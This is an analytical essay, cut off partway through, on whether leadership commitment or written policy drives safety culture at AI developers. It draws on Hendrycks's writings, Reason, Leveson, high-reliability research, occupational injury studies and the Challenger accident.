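# Leadership commitment and safety culture at AI developers

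## The claim and its use in writing on AI risk

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how seriously an organization's members treat safety and how they act on it. The idea comes from the study of accidents in nuclear power, spaceflight and other hazardous industries, where broken equipment and missing procedures often explain only part of what went wrong. In the early 2020s, some writers on AI risk adopted the idea, reasoning that companies building the most capable AI systems also handle a hazardous technology, and one they understand less well than nuclear engineers understand reactors.

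Discussions of safety culture usually turn to leadership commitment, the priority that top managers give to safety. It is visible in their decisions, their spending and their treatment of people who raise concerns. A safety policy is a written statement of an organization's safety goals, rules and responsibilities, and a company can have either one without the other. Much of the hope people place in safety culture rests on high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Air traffic control is a standard example.

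The claim about leaders has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, leadership commitment is one necessary part of a safety culture, and other things, such as written rules, can matter too. In the strong form, leaders set the culture, and written policy matters little without it.

The strong form claims both that a company's safety culture comes from its leaders and that rules have little effect without that culture. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. For example, they could think that rules have little effect in a careless company, but that the carelessness came from the profession its engineers trained in rather than from the chief executive. Which form is true matters in practice. If only the weak form is true, a regulator can make a badly led company safer by writing better rules for it. If the strong form is true, those rules will mostly produce paperwork, and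 making the company safer means changing its leaders or their incentives.

### Three texts by Dan Hendrycks and coauthors

The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, did much to bring these ideas into writing on AI risk. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wanted to give AI researchers the vocabulary that safety engineers already use. They argue against looking for a single root cause of an accident, because complex systems fail through many factors that interact, some of them only indirectly. They instead list contributing factors, including safety culture, which they define as the "attitudes and beliefs of system creators towards safety". They quote Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, as saying that culture is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents".

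That quotation is the closest the paper comes to ranking the factors, and it has little support. It comes from a 2020 workshop presentation in which Leveson introduced her accident model, and Hendrycks and Mazeika add no argument of their own for putting culture first. The quotation also doesn't mention leaders. Leaders appear further down the list under "leadership epistemics", meaning how aware, prudent or wise they are, or how good the organization's collective intelligence is. That entry is about judgment, and a chief executive could care a great deal about safety and still judge the risks badly. The list has separate entries for the safety team's budget and headcount, the field's incentives, competitive pressure, and rules and regulations.

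Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers can improve their field's safety culture from below, by building datasets and benchmarks that make safety problems concrete enough to work on, until concern for safety becomes normal. The paper's approach does not rely on management.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published a year later, mentions leadership commitment explicitly. Organizational risks are one of its four main categories. The paper describes safety culture as "one of the most important human factors" in preventing catastrophes, and says it requires "not only rules and procedures" but also people at every level who have internalized them and see safety as a goal rather than a constraint. According to the paper, organizations with strong safety cultures often have committed leaders, personal accountability for everyone, and open communication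 in which people can raise problems without being punished.

The words "often" and "such as" make that sentence a description of what strong cultures tend to look like. It doesn't rank leadership above accountability or open communication, or present leadership as the source of the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2014 US National Research Council report on the Fukushima nuclear accident for the three traits, and cite Leveson's book only for the broader point that culture matters.

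Other passages in the same paper are in tension with the strong form of the claim. They present safety culture as one layer in the "Swiss cheese model", in which safety depends on a stack of imperfect barriers, each covering some of the holes in the others. Other layers include red teaming (paying people to attack a system and find its weaknesses), information security and the detection of anomalous behavior. If the model is right, another barrier can sometimes stop what a poor safety culture lets through. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that bad norms might come from academia ("publish or perish"), startups ("move fast and break things") and new hires who often don't care about safety. None of these sources is the developer's leadership, although leaders presumably have some say in hiring.

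The paper comes closest to the second half of the strong form where it describes safety at AI developers with weak organizational safety as merely a matter of ticking boxes. It also warns about safetywashing, which means overstating one's commitment to safety or presenting other work as safety work. A company might advertise its dedication to safety while only a handful of its researchers work on reducing risk. Or it might improve a model's reasoning and announce that the model now adheres better to human values, when the main effect is a more capable model. Safetywashing is possible because a company's stated policy and real priorities can diverge without outsiders noticing. This is a good reason to distrust policies as evidence about a company, but a weaker reason to think that policies have no effect.

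The third text is Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). Its first chapter repeats the sentence about the three traits word for word. The chapter on safety engineering discusses safety culture more fully, as the last of six "systemic factors", after regulation, social pressure, technosolutionism (the habit of answering every problem with technology), competitive pressure and the cost of safety measures. The definition has changed slightly since 2022. Beliefs alone no longer count as culture, which now covers how seriously people take safety "and how that translates into their actions".

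In that list, regulation includes both government laws and an organization's internal policies. Hendrycks writes that the more stringent and better targeted these requirements are, the safer a system is likely to be. His claim does not depend on who is in charge, so it is hard to reconcile with the idea that written policy matters little by itself.

A passage a few pages earlier in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* offers better support for the strong form of the claim. In it, Hendrycks goes through environmental scientist Donella Meadows's list of twelve places to intervene in a system, usually arranged from least to most effective. Rules rank fairly high, the system's goal ranks higher, and the mindset behind the goal ranks higher still. Applied to a company, this order suggests that changing the company's purpose would do more than changing its rules. But the list covers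 systems of every kind, and it doesn't cover whether a company's goal is set by its executives or by others, such as investors or competitors.

The material accompanying the textbook also emphasizes culture in general. According to the launch announcement for the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a robust safety culture is crucial so that organizations "do not prioritize profit at the expense of safety". The online summary of the chapter's section on organizations, *Organizational Risks*, warns that accidents are likely without a culture of safety. Its review questions cover past disasters, the value of a questioning attitude and the habits of HROs, but not leaders.

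These passages support the view that safety culture matters a great deal, that committed leaders are one of its usual signs, and that rules depend on people taking them seriously, but none of them states the strong form of the claim.

### The story of the chief risk officer

Hendrycks and colleagues do illustrate the strong form, though, in a short story called "Weak Safety Culture", which the textbook reprints. Its central character is a chief risk officer (CRO), a senior executive responsible for assessing and limiting an organization's risks. The company hired the CRO only to comply with regulation.

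The story opens with the company deciding whether to train a new model. The CRO points out that the company's previous system already showed worrying hacking abilities, and that the safeguards against misuse, though promising, aren't robust enough for a much more capable model. The rule has worked so far, because it put someone in the room whose job was to raise these concerns. The other executives reply that the procedures are good enough, that competitors do much less, and that research on safeguards will have advanced by the time of release. Outnumbered, the CRO reluctantly signs off. The rule led to a warning and a formal sign-off, but the executives' priorities determined what the company did.

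A few months after the release, police arrest a hacker who used the model to try to breach a large bank. The attempt failed, but the hacker, though fairly inexperienced, got further than any hacker before. The company blocks the particular kind of help the model gave and changes nothing fundamental. It has followed a procedure of sorts by finding and fixing a fault, but management was free to decide how far to look beyond that fault and did not look further.

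The company then has to decide on an even larger system. The CRO argues that the safeguards have now clearly failed and asks for a delay so that ongoing research can improve them. The other executives find the same incident reassuring, since the hacker accomplished nothing and the company patched the problem. "That's what you said the last time, and it turned out to be fine," the chief executive answers. No rule requires the company to treat a near miss as a warning, so the executives can count it as a success.

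The CRO resigns but stays silent because every employee had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticizing the company. A more agreeable successor quickly approves the plan. A month after the new model's release, it emerges that terrorists have used the model to break into government systems and steal nuclear and biological secrets.

The resignation is the most informative step on the question of rules and leaders. The requirement to employ a CRO stays in force throughout, and the company meets it by replacing the person in the role. The non-disparagement agreement keeps the public from learning that anyone objected. Written rules and agreements have force in this company where management wants them to, or where management could go to court over them.

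The story is invented, so it proves nothing. It can also be read as a story about a badly drafted rule. The rule created the CRO's position without giving the CRO a secure job, a line to the board of directors or a way to alert a regulator. The approval process evidently included the CRO's signature, but that signature was no more independent than the CRO. If the rule had fixed these defects, the company might have delayed the second model even with the same complacent executives. On this reading, the story is an argument against weak rules more than against rules in general.

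### Two tensions in the 2023 paper

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to lean toward the second reading, judging by the recommendations that follow the story in their paper. (The textbook's first chapter leaves these recommendations out.) They want AI developers to employ a chief risk officer, as is common in finance and medicine, and to have an internal audit team that checks how well risk management works and reports directly to the board. Decisions to train a model or deploy it more widely should not depend on the "whims" of the chief executive, and the chief risk officer should review them carefully. Before training starts, the company should have to make a positive case that its plans are safe, instead of waiting for someone else to show that they aren't. They also want a substantial share of staff and budget to go to safety research, "say, at least 30 percent of research scientists". For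 comparison, they estimated that fifty papers on general capabilities were being published at the time for every one on safety.

Leadership commitment is a mark of a strong safety culture, yet much of this program exists to constrain leaders. The two are compatible if the checks are meant as insurance, because a careful chief executive can set up checks that will still bind a tired or frightened one, or a successor. But someone has to want the checks in the first place, and management keeps control over most of them afterward. The CRO can review a decision but not veto it, and the story already showed what a company can do about an inconvenient CRO. The audit team is the best protected because it answers to the board, but it assesses risk management and does not decide on releases.

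The 30 percent target has a similar weakness. Someone at the company must decide which work counts as safety research, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that most organizations at the frontier have a limited understanding of this. A management that cared only about the number could reach it by relabeling other work, which is safetywashing by their own definition. The strong form of the claim has some merit for this proposal, at least, because the rule's value depends largely on the honesty of the people who apply it.

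The second, deeper tension concerns competition. In their chapter on organizations, Hendrycks and colleagues state that organizations with a strong safety culture can avoid catastrophes. In the previous chapter, they are much more pessimistic about what good values can achieve at an AI company. They argue that businesses that follow rigorous safety procedures will be slower and risk losing out to rivals, and that even those that want to take more care are likely to be swept along by the competition. Their first example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit and moved to a "capped-profit" structure in 2019, when it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Their second is Anthropic, founded by safety-focused employees who had left OpenAI. It started out with safety research, became convinced that it had to commercialize, and now adds to the competitive pressure itself. Hendrycks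 and colleagues write that many employees of both companies care about safety, but that "these values do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

The sentence is about employees, but the reasoning also applies to chief executives. If a company that slows down fails, then a leader who puts safety first must either abandon that priority or lose the company. Taken literally, that would undercut both forms of the claim, since committed leaders could not sustain a safety culture for long.

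Hendrycks and colleagues don't reconcile the two chapters directly, but the paper's structure suggests a partial answer. They treat races and organizational failures as separate sources of risk that can feed each other. The chapter on organizations opens by arguing that catastrophes happen even where competition is weak, citing the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl among its examples. Safety culture would therefore still be needed if the race ended, but this doesn't show that it can survive the race. The paper's examples of success are nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control systems, and at least the last two have no rival trying to beat them to market. The textbook acknowledges a similar point. HRO methods presuppose that safety is a priority, and in many profit-maximizing organizations safety conflicts with the main mission.

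*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) concludes that an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover, would most probably happen because people had not managed to cooperate and end the race to build AI. It proposes remedies including government regulation that holds every developer to a common standard, so that careful companies don't fall behind their competitors.

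## What Reason, Leveson and high-reliability research say about leaders

The researchers whose work underlies these AI texts agree that leaders matter, but disagree about how much an organization should depend on them. Nancy Leveson gives top managers the most weight. The psychologist James Reason wants a culture that works whoever is in charge. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations describe workplaces where, at busy times, decisions pass to the people with the most relevant skill, whatever their rank.

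### How a leader's priorities reach the workforce

Reason, Leveson and high-reliability researchers give roughly the same account of how leaders affect safety, starting with ordinary decisions about budgets, schedules and promotions. In the chapter "In Search of Safety" of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, Reason asks whether a job managing safety leads to fast promotion or is a place to put burned-out executives.

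Employees work out from such decisions what management really wants. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, gives an example from the Royal Navy of the 1860s to 1880s. Britain was not at war with any major power and steam was replacing sail, so officers kept idle crews busy with polishing. A gleaming ship became the main way to get promoted. Sailors took watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept water out, without anyone having to order them to make the ship less safe.

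What employees infer also affects what they tell their superiors. People keep quiet about problems if they expect reprisals or doubt that management will act. Leveson adds that bad news can get milder, or disappear, as it moves up a hierarchy. In 2006, an airliner crashed after taking off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky. Senior air traffic managers had ordered the airport's managers to cut the control tower's budget and to staff the tower and the radar separately. The airport's managers could not do both, so they cut the budget and ignored the staffing order without their superiors knowing.

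Leaders then base their next decisions on the information that has reached them. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe this as part of a safety control structure, the layers of people, rules and feedback that keep a system within safe limits. Policies, standards and resources flow down through the layers, and status reports, risk assessments and incident reports flow back up. If the reports are missing or wrong, managers' understanding of the operation grows less accurate. An executive who has punished people for bad news may therefore later make a dangerous decision in good faith.

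This account is plausible, but it gives leaders little specific guidance. *A review of the literature on effective leadership behaviours for safety*, funded by the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found wide agreement that leadership is central to safety. It found no such agreement on what leaders should do, or which leaders should do it. Very little of the large literature on leadership dealt with safety, particularly in industries with major hazards.

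### Leveson's case for top management

Leveson comes closest to the strong form of the claim. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she calls top management's concern about safety "the most important factor" separating safe companies from otherwise similar unsafe ones. She takes this ranking from older comparisons of companies. She also writes that top-level management "sets the culture", which is almost word for word the first half of the strong form.

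Leveson judges commitment by what managers do. Committed managers get personally involved, assign capable people to safety, and give them suitable objectives and resources. They set up a control structure and respond when others take the initiative. On the B-1B bomber program, for example, the program manager or deputy chaired the meetings where the safety decisions were made, so contractors understood that managers were committed to safety.

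Leveson's practical test is whether employees believe management will support them if they choose safety over the demands of production. A company can't pass it just by publishing a document. But employees may be wrong about their managers, especially if nobody has yet had to give up much production for safety.

Leveson disagrees with the strong form about written policy. Some companies have told her they don't need a safety policy because "everyone knows safety is important in our business". She thinks the lack of a policy suggests to employees that they may trade safety away when it conflicts with something else. A good policy states which goal comes first and who is responsible for what, and it has to be usable. She considers an instruction to "be mindful of weak signals" useless because nobody can define "mindful" or "weak signals". She would rather tell employees that they must immediately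 report anything they think is unsafe.

A safety policy works only if employees see management act on it. Leveson explains culture using a model from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided it into three levels. The top level consists of everyday practices and products, such as hazard analyses and procedures. The middle level consists of the organization's stated rules and values, including its safety policy. The bottom level consists of assumptions that people seldom notice or state, and these shape both levels above.

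A new policy changes the middle level and perhaps the surface. If the assumptions at the bottom stay the same, the company may end up with what Leveson calls a "paperwork culture", where employees spend most of their time proving that a system is safe and little time making it safe. She takes the idea partly from the official report on the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan in 2006. The report criticized a "culture of paper safety".

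Leveson makes two other points that suggest commitment is less decisive than it seems. She argues that most managers already care about safety but misunderstand what it requires and what it costs, and that good intentions fail without good information about hazards, incidents and the state of the safeguards. She also warns against making everyone responsible for safety without putting anyone in charge of it. The builders of early American intercontinental missiles tried that in the 1950s, and learned from a large number of incidents that they needed someone in charge.

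It is harder to accept Leveson's claim that the conflict between safety and a company's other goals is a "myth". In one of her examples, US regulators wanted to stop power press workers from putting their hands under the ram, but dropped the idea after protests about lost output. One manufacturer later made the change anyway, and its production rose by 5 to 15 percent.

One manufacturer's experience can't support such a broad conclusion. Leveson and colleagues themselves write in their 2009 paper that the best way for an organization to achieve its other goals often doesn't minimize risk. Reason calls the conflict between safety and production "inevitable", at least in the short term. He cites estimates from oil exploration in which returns rise from about 8 percent at very low risk to 15 percent at high risk. These views are compatible if safety pays off only in the long run, but a chief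 executive could lose the job before then.

### Reason's "CEO-proof" culture

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason describes the ideal safety culture as an engine that keeps running "regardless of the leadership's personality or current commercial concerns". He admits that real organizations will find this hard to achieve.

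Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model, makes a strong case for caring about culture. Hendrycks and colleagues treat safety culture as one slice in the model, but Reason gives it a larger role. A well-defended system has many different barriers in different parts of the organization, so only something equally widespread can weaken them all, and culture is the most likely candidate. A poor culture both opens holes in the barriers and leaves known ones unrepaired. This argument makes culture more important than the single-slice version does, but it doesn't show that the culture comes from leaders.

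Reason thinks managers can build a safety culture by changing practices. Adults' values are very hard to change on purpose, but an organization can change how it handles reports, discipline and training, and beliefs may follow. He divides safety culture into four parts.

In a reporting culture, people report their own errors and near misses. Reason's main example is a US aviation reporting system run by NASA, which removes identifying details from the reports. The aviation regulator waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days and meets a few other conditions. In 1995 the system received more than 30,000 reports.

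People will report problems only if they expect to be treated fairly, which requires a just culture. Reason rejects both punishing all unsafe acts and excusing all of them. He recommends asking whether another person with similar training and experience would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual achieves nothing. He suggests that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

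A flexible culture lets control pass to experts at the scene when pressure rises. An organization with a learning culture draws the right conclusions from all this information and carries out reforms. Reason expects carrying out the reforms to be the hardest step, and concedes that a book can do little to give top managers the will to do it.

The aviation waiver is a good counterexample to the second half of the strong form. It is a regulator's written rule that seems to have made pilots more willing to report mistakes without relying on the goodwill of any airline's chief executive.

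It is less certain that more reporting means fewer accidents. At British Airways, reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and the number the airline graded as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. But Reason also cites a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a reporting scheme produced more suggestions but no significant drop in accidents. After workers were trained to recognize critical incidents, injuries became 56 percent less severe, though accidents were no less frequent.

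Reason writes in *In Search of Safety* that a good safety culture "has to be CEO-proof", since chief executives change jobs often. Yet he also writes that safety culture is driven by commitment, competence and awareness of danger, and he assigns all three to top management. It is hard to see how a culture can depend on its leaders' commitment and also survive without it. Perhaps one set of leaders can establish practices that are awkward for the next to undo, but a later chief executive could still underfund the safety department.

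In the 1997 chapter, too, Reason needs leaders to build the culture but doesn't trust them to maintain it. Near the end, he imagines a manager who has ticked off every component and asks which board members are responsible for organizational safety and how many levels separate the person handling safety information from the chief executive.

### High-reliability organizations and the limits of rank

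HRO research started from success. In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power. Roberts recalls in *Organizing for Reliability* that they looked at how organizations with a disposition to fail had managed not to. In 1999 the organizational theorist Karl Weick and two coauthors condensed the findings into five features:

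- **Preoccupation with failure:** members study near misses and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** people with different expertise offer competing interpretations of the same event.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** the organization pays close attention to what is happening on the front line.
- **Commitment to resilience:** members expect surprises and practice improvising solutions.
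- **Deference to expertise:** decisions go to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank.

(Weick later turned these into advice for managers with Kathleen Sutcliffe. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarizes the first piece of advice as paying attention to weak signals, which is close to the instruction Leveson finds useless.)

Leadership commitment is not one of the five, but this doesn't mean HRO researchers think it unimportant. La Porte and Paula Consolini had earlier reported that leaders of HROs put both performance and safety first, and that everyone agreed on these goals. But if the leaders of every organization in the sample cared about safety, the research can't show what would have happened under leaders who didn't.

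Deference to expertise conflicts with control from the top. On one aircraft carrier, with about 70 of its 90 aircraft flying, senior enlisted men would "advise commanders, gently direct lieutenants and cow ensigns". AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), which draws lessons for AI from high-reliability organizations, says anyone in such an organization can raise an alarm and halt operations. An executive who insisted on approving each decision would slow the work down and would often know less than the person asking for approval.

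Yet the arrangement depends on hierarchy. Following Weick, Reason argues that an organization must first train people to share the same assumptions, so that they act consistently without supervision. Many key people in the organizations the Berkeley group studied had military backgrounds. Once the busy period ended, these organizations returned to control by rank. On this account, leaders do much of their safety work before an emergency starts.

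### Perrow's pessimism and Leveson's reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any of this would be enough. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he developed normal accident theory, which concerns systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and in which faults spread too quickly for people to understand and respond. Perrow argued that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the management. Backup equipment can make matters worse by adding complexity. If he is right, leaders committed to safety may do best not to build some systems at all.

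Leveson and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic. His theory puts nuclear weapons and airliners in the most dangerous category, but they point out that no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and that airliners had a very low accident rate. Oil refineries, which should be safer under his theory, had many accidents. They also argue that complexity is partly a design choice. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake.

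They are just as critical of HRO theory. Its founders chose organizations with good safety records, but this doesn't establish that the practices they observed caused those records. Those organizations also had unusual advantages. They had nearly complete technical knowledge of their operations, their technology changed slowly, and safety seldom conflicted with their other goals. For example, the researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences.

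Leveson and colleagues also question how much decision-making to leave to the front line. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, but this works because aborting is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come too close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot can't see the whole situation, so someone has to design the runways and procedures to prevent a collision. Senior managers are therefore still responsible for the system's design, even when they defer to front-line expertise.

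### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

AI developers lack most of the advantages that HROs had. Researchers often struggle to explain why a deep learning system works, even in hindsight, and developers replace their models quickly. Many also have to make money, unlike the US Navy. The power to halt operations may transfer better to AI developers. Pausing a training run seems similar to aborting a carrier landing, since waiting is usually safe. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on is more like halting operations at the busy airport, where waiting is less safe.

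Some writers on AI are more hopeful about HROs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes norms for researchers that resemble HRO principles, including a preoccupation with failure and the use of outside experts as critics. These habits don't require a full understanding of the technology, and looking for failures is arguably more valuable when that understanding is lacking. But adopting these habits doesn't reproduce the conditions in which they worked for HROs.

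Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also reject the idea that AI is too novel for the lessons of older industries. (AUC measures a model's performance, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety.) Unlike Hendrycks, they are impatient with talk of existential risk, but their argument about culture bears directly on his claims. They write that a company can't install a culture like an operating system. Culture makes certain safety actions possible and legitimate, but it doesn't perform them. For example, it may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on whether the organization has already chosen to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

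For the same reason, they doubt the value of just appointing an official critic. In experiments on teams, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't genuine or teammates saw it as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. The chief risk officer in Hendrycks's story was sincere and well informed, but had no real power.

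Kroll and colleagues describe a more encouraging example from the technology industry. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use an "error budget" that limits how much failure a service may have. Exceeding the limit can delay the launch of new features. Leaders can often override it, but engineers deliberately make that difficult, and an override requires a formal review afterward. The written limit makes a difference only because leaders agreed to it before they knew which launch it would delay.

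An outage is an easy case, though, because customers notice it and it quickly costs the company money. A company has less reason to bind itself to preventing harms that fall mainly on outsiders or take years to appear. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety goes against a company's interests in both the short and the long term, the commitment has to come from outside forces, such as regulation.

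## Evidence from other hazardous industries

Researchers cannot run the ideal test of the claim about leaders, which would randomly assign committed and careless chief executives to similar companies and count the disasters over several decades. They have instead compared companies with good and bad safety records, surveyed workers, coached supervisors and reconstructed accidents. Most of the statistical work concerns everyday injuries because there are too few catastrophes to analyze.

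### Comparisons between companies

Leveson's claim that top management's concern is "the most important factor" rests on little evidence. In her book chapter *Managing Safety and the Safety Culture*, where she makes the claim, she cites a 1982 article by the safety researcher Urban Kjellén that evaluated safety information systems at six medium-sized and large firms. Later in the chapter, she cites another of his publications for a similar ranking, which puts management concern first and a good safety information system second. Six firms can form at most three matched pairs, which is too few to rank the causes of accidents.

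In the 1970s, American researchers ran larger matched comparisons, pairing firms of similar size in the same industry, one with many more injuries than the other, and looking for other differences between them. For *An Inquiry into Factors That Might Explain Differences in Occupational Accident Experience* (1971), Shafai-Sahrai visited eleven such pairs in Michigan and asked ten yes-or-no questions about each firm's top management, such as whether the top manager personally carried out safety inspections. The low-injury firms received 70 yes answers out of a possible 110, and the high-injury firms received 44. The low-injury firm scored higher in eight pairs and lower in one, and two pairs tied.

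All 22 top managers, at low-injury and high-injury firms alike, regularly received safety reports. But in nine of the low-injury firms and only three of the high-injury firms, top management also held sessions to compare the results of safety plans with their objectives. This fits Leveson's view that managers show commitment through what they do.

But management involvement was only one of several differences. The average age of employees and the provision of recreation programs both passed a stricter statistical test than management involvement did. Recreation programs probably don't prevent many injuries directly. Shafai-Sahrai suggests that a company that provides them is also likely to care about its workers' safety, but such a company may simply be richer or better run. Matching firms by size and industry can also miss important differences. In the furniture pair, the two managements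 had equal scores, yet one firm's injury rate was more than three times the other's. A university owned the firm with the higher rate, and most of its workers were students.

The same study found little connection between a firm's injuries and the quality or number of its safety rules, which seems to support the second half of the strong form. But low-injury firms did have better guards and safety devices on their machines. These can protect workers even if the chief executive has no interest in safety, and regulators can require them.

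A larger study, *Safety Program Practices in High Versus Low Accident Rate Companies* (Cohen, Smith and Cohen, 1975), found much less evidence that leadership matters. It used questionnaires mailed to 96 pairs of Wisconsin factories, with replies from both factories in 42 pairs. The median injury rate was four times as high in the high-injury group as in the low-injury group, yet the two groups answered most questions alike. The low-injury factories were slightly more likely to include their highest-ranking safety official in top management, and twelve of them had a full-time safety director, compared with seven of the high-injury factories. The groups did not differ noticeably in how regularly management meetings covered safety. This is only weak evidence against the importance of leaders, since a questionnaire about company practices is a poor measure of how much top managers care about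 safety.

Some safety measures were more common in the high-injury factories, which more often had safety officers with formal training and had more people working on safety part-time. Cohen and colleagues suspected that bad records had pushed managers into action. Such reverse causation can make useful measures look useless or even harmful. Chance also affected the comparison. The researchers had chosen factories for their extreme injury rates in 1972, and by 1973 the ratio between the two groups' rates had fallen from 4:1 to about 2:1. Some of the factories had probably had an unusually good or bad year in 1972.

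Studies that cover only successful companies share the main weakness of HRO research. *Safety Program Practices In Record Holding Plants* (Cleveland, Cohen and colleagues, 1979), a report from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), surveyed five companies and found strong management commitment, along with good hazard identification, engineering controls and training. The survey had no unsuccessful plants for comparison. In a 1975 report, three of the four researchers had criticized earlier surveys of award winners for the same flaw.

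A later review, *Overview of the relationship between organizational and workplace factors and injury rates*, combined ten studies that each compared at least 20 workplaces. Factors consistently linked to fewer injuries included giving workers more power in general matters and delegating safety activities. Managers can choose to do both, but they have to give up some control.

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason reports that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, a 42-fold difference. Airlines fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards, so he attributes the "lion's share" of the difference to safety culture, though he says national and company resources also matter.

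Reason argues by elimination, but he doesn't rule out enough other explanations. Airlines also differ in the airports they use, the weather they fly through and the strictness of their national regulators. Fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can greatly change a small airline's record, and comparing the best airlines with the worst exaggerates the effect of luck. Even if culture explained most of the gap, the figures wouldn't show how much of that culture came from the airlines' leaders.

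### Surveys and field experiments

Surveys give more direct evidence of what employees think of their managers. They usually measure safety climate, which is how much priority employees say safety really has where they work. A 2009 meta-analysis by the psychologist Michael Christian and colleagues pooled the results of many studies. It found that, of the factors examined, a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries.

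A better safety climate is modestly associated with fewer injuries. Meta-analyses have mostly found correlations between about −0.1 and −0.4, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that one measure statistically accounts for in the other, so −0.2 corresponds to 4 percent of the variation in injuries and −0.4 to 16 percent. Measurement error can hide part of a relationship, so culture may matter more than these shares suggest, but they fall far short of showing that little else matters.

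In another meta-analysis, published by Jeremy Beus and colleagues in 2010, employees' perception of management's commitment predicted injuries more robustly than any other part of safety climate. That is probably the best statistical support for emphasizing leaders. However, past injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt may well conclude that management doesn't care, even if they thought otherwise before.

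In Sharon Clarke's 2013 meta-analysis of leadership styles, leaders who inspired their employees mainly encouraged them to volunteer for safety activities, while leaders who actively monitored work and corrected mistakes were important for getting people to follow the rules. This suggests that a written rule depends on someone enforcing it, but that person may be a supervisor several levels below the chief executive.

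Experiments can deal with reverse causation because the researcher decides whose behavior to change. In a field experiment published in 2002, the organizational psychologist Dov Zohar repeatedly interviewed workers about their recent conversations with their supervisors. He gave the supervisors weekly feedback on how often these conversations concerned safety, and the supervisors' managers used the same figures to stress that safety was a high priority. Supervisors in the experimental groups began to talk about safety more often, while those in the control groups did not. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs and safety climate scores improved.

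This is good evidence that managers' behavior affects safety, at least for minor injuries. But Zohar changed the behavior of line supervisors, with help from the managers directly above them. The experiment didn't test what happens when a chief executive changes priorities, or whether supervisors could keep up their new habits under a chief executive who wanted them to stop.

It is also risky to draw conclusions about catastrophes from minor injuries. Slips and falls happen often enough for managers to see whether their efforts to prevent them are working. A major explosion can come from a combination of faults that has never occurred before, and measures against minor injuries, such as gloves and handrails, won't prevent it. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Before then, the company had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were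 safe. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting that day. They had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss a day of work.

AI developers have the same problem if they treat frequent, minor failures, such as rude or inaccurate answers, as evidence about rare, severe ones.

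### Challenger, Columbia and Deepwater Horizon

Accident histories examine catastrophes directly and can trace how a decision led to a loss. Their weakness is hindsight, because investigators start with a disaster and look back for warnings. They seldom examine similar organizations that ignored similar warnings and had no disaster.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a poor example of an accident at an organization free from outside pressure, though Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as evidence that catastrophes happen even with little competition. NASA had promised frequent, routine flights and was working toward 24 a year. It was not racing another space shuttle, but it competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites. The presidential commission that investigated the accident identified the demanding launch schedule as a contributing factor.

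The immediate cause of the Challenger disaster was the failure of a rubber O-ring seal in one of the booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working and recommended a delay. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers. NASA's most senior launch officials did not hear about the objection before the launch.

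In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA launched the shuttle because it had gradually come to accept more risk, not because a few managers were ruthless. Engineers had first seen damage to the O-rings years earlier. They analyzed it and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle kept flying. When worse damage appeared, they widened their idea of what was acceptable, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The people involved mostly followed NASA's formal procedures for reviewing and accepting risks.

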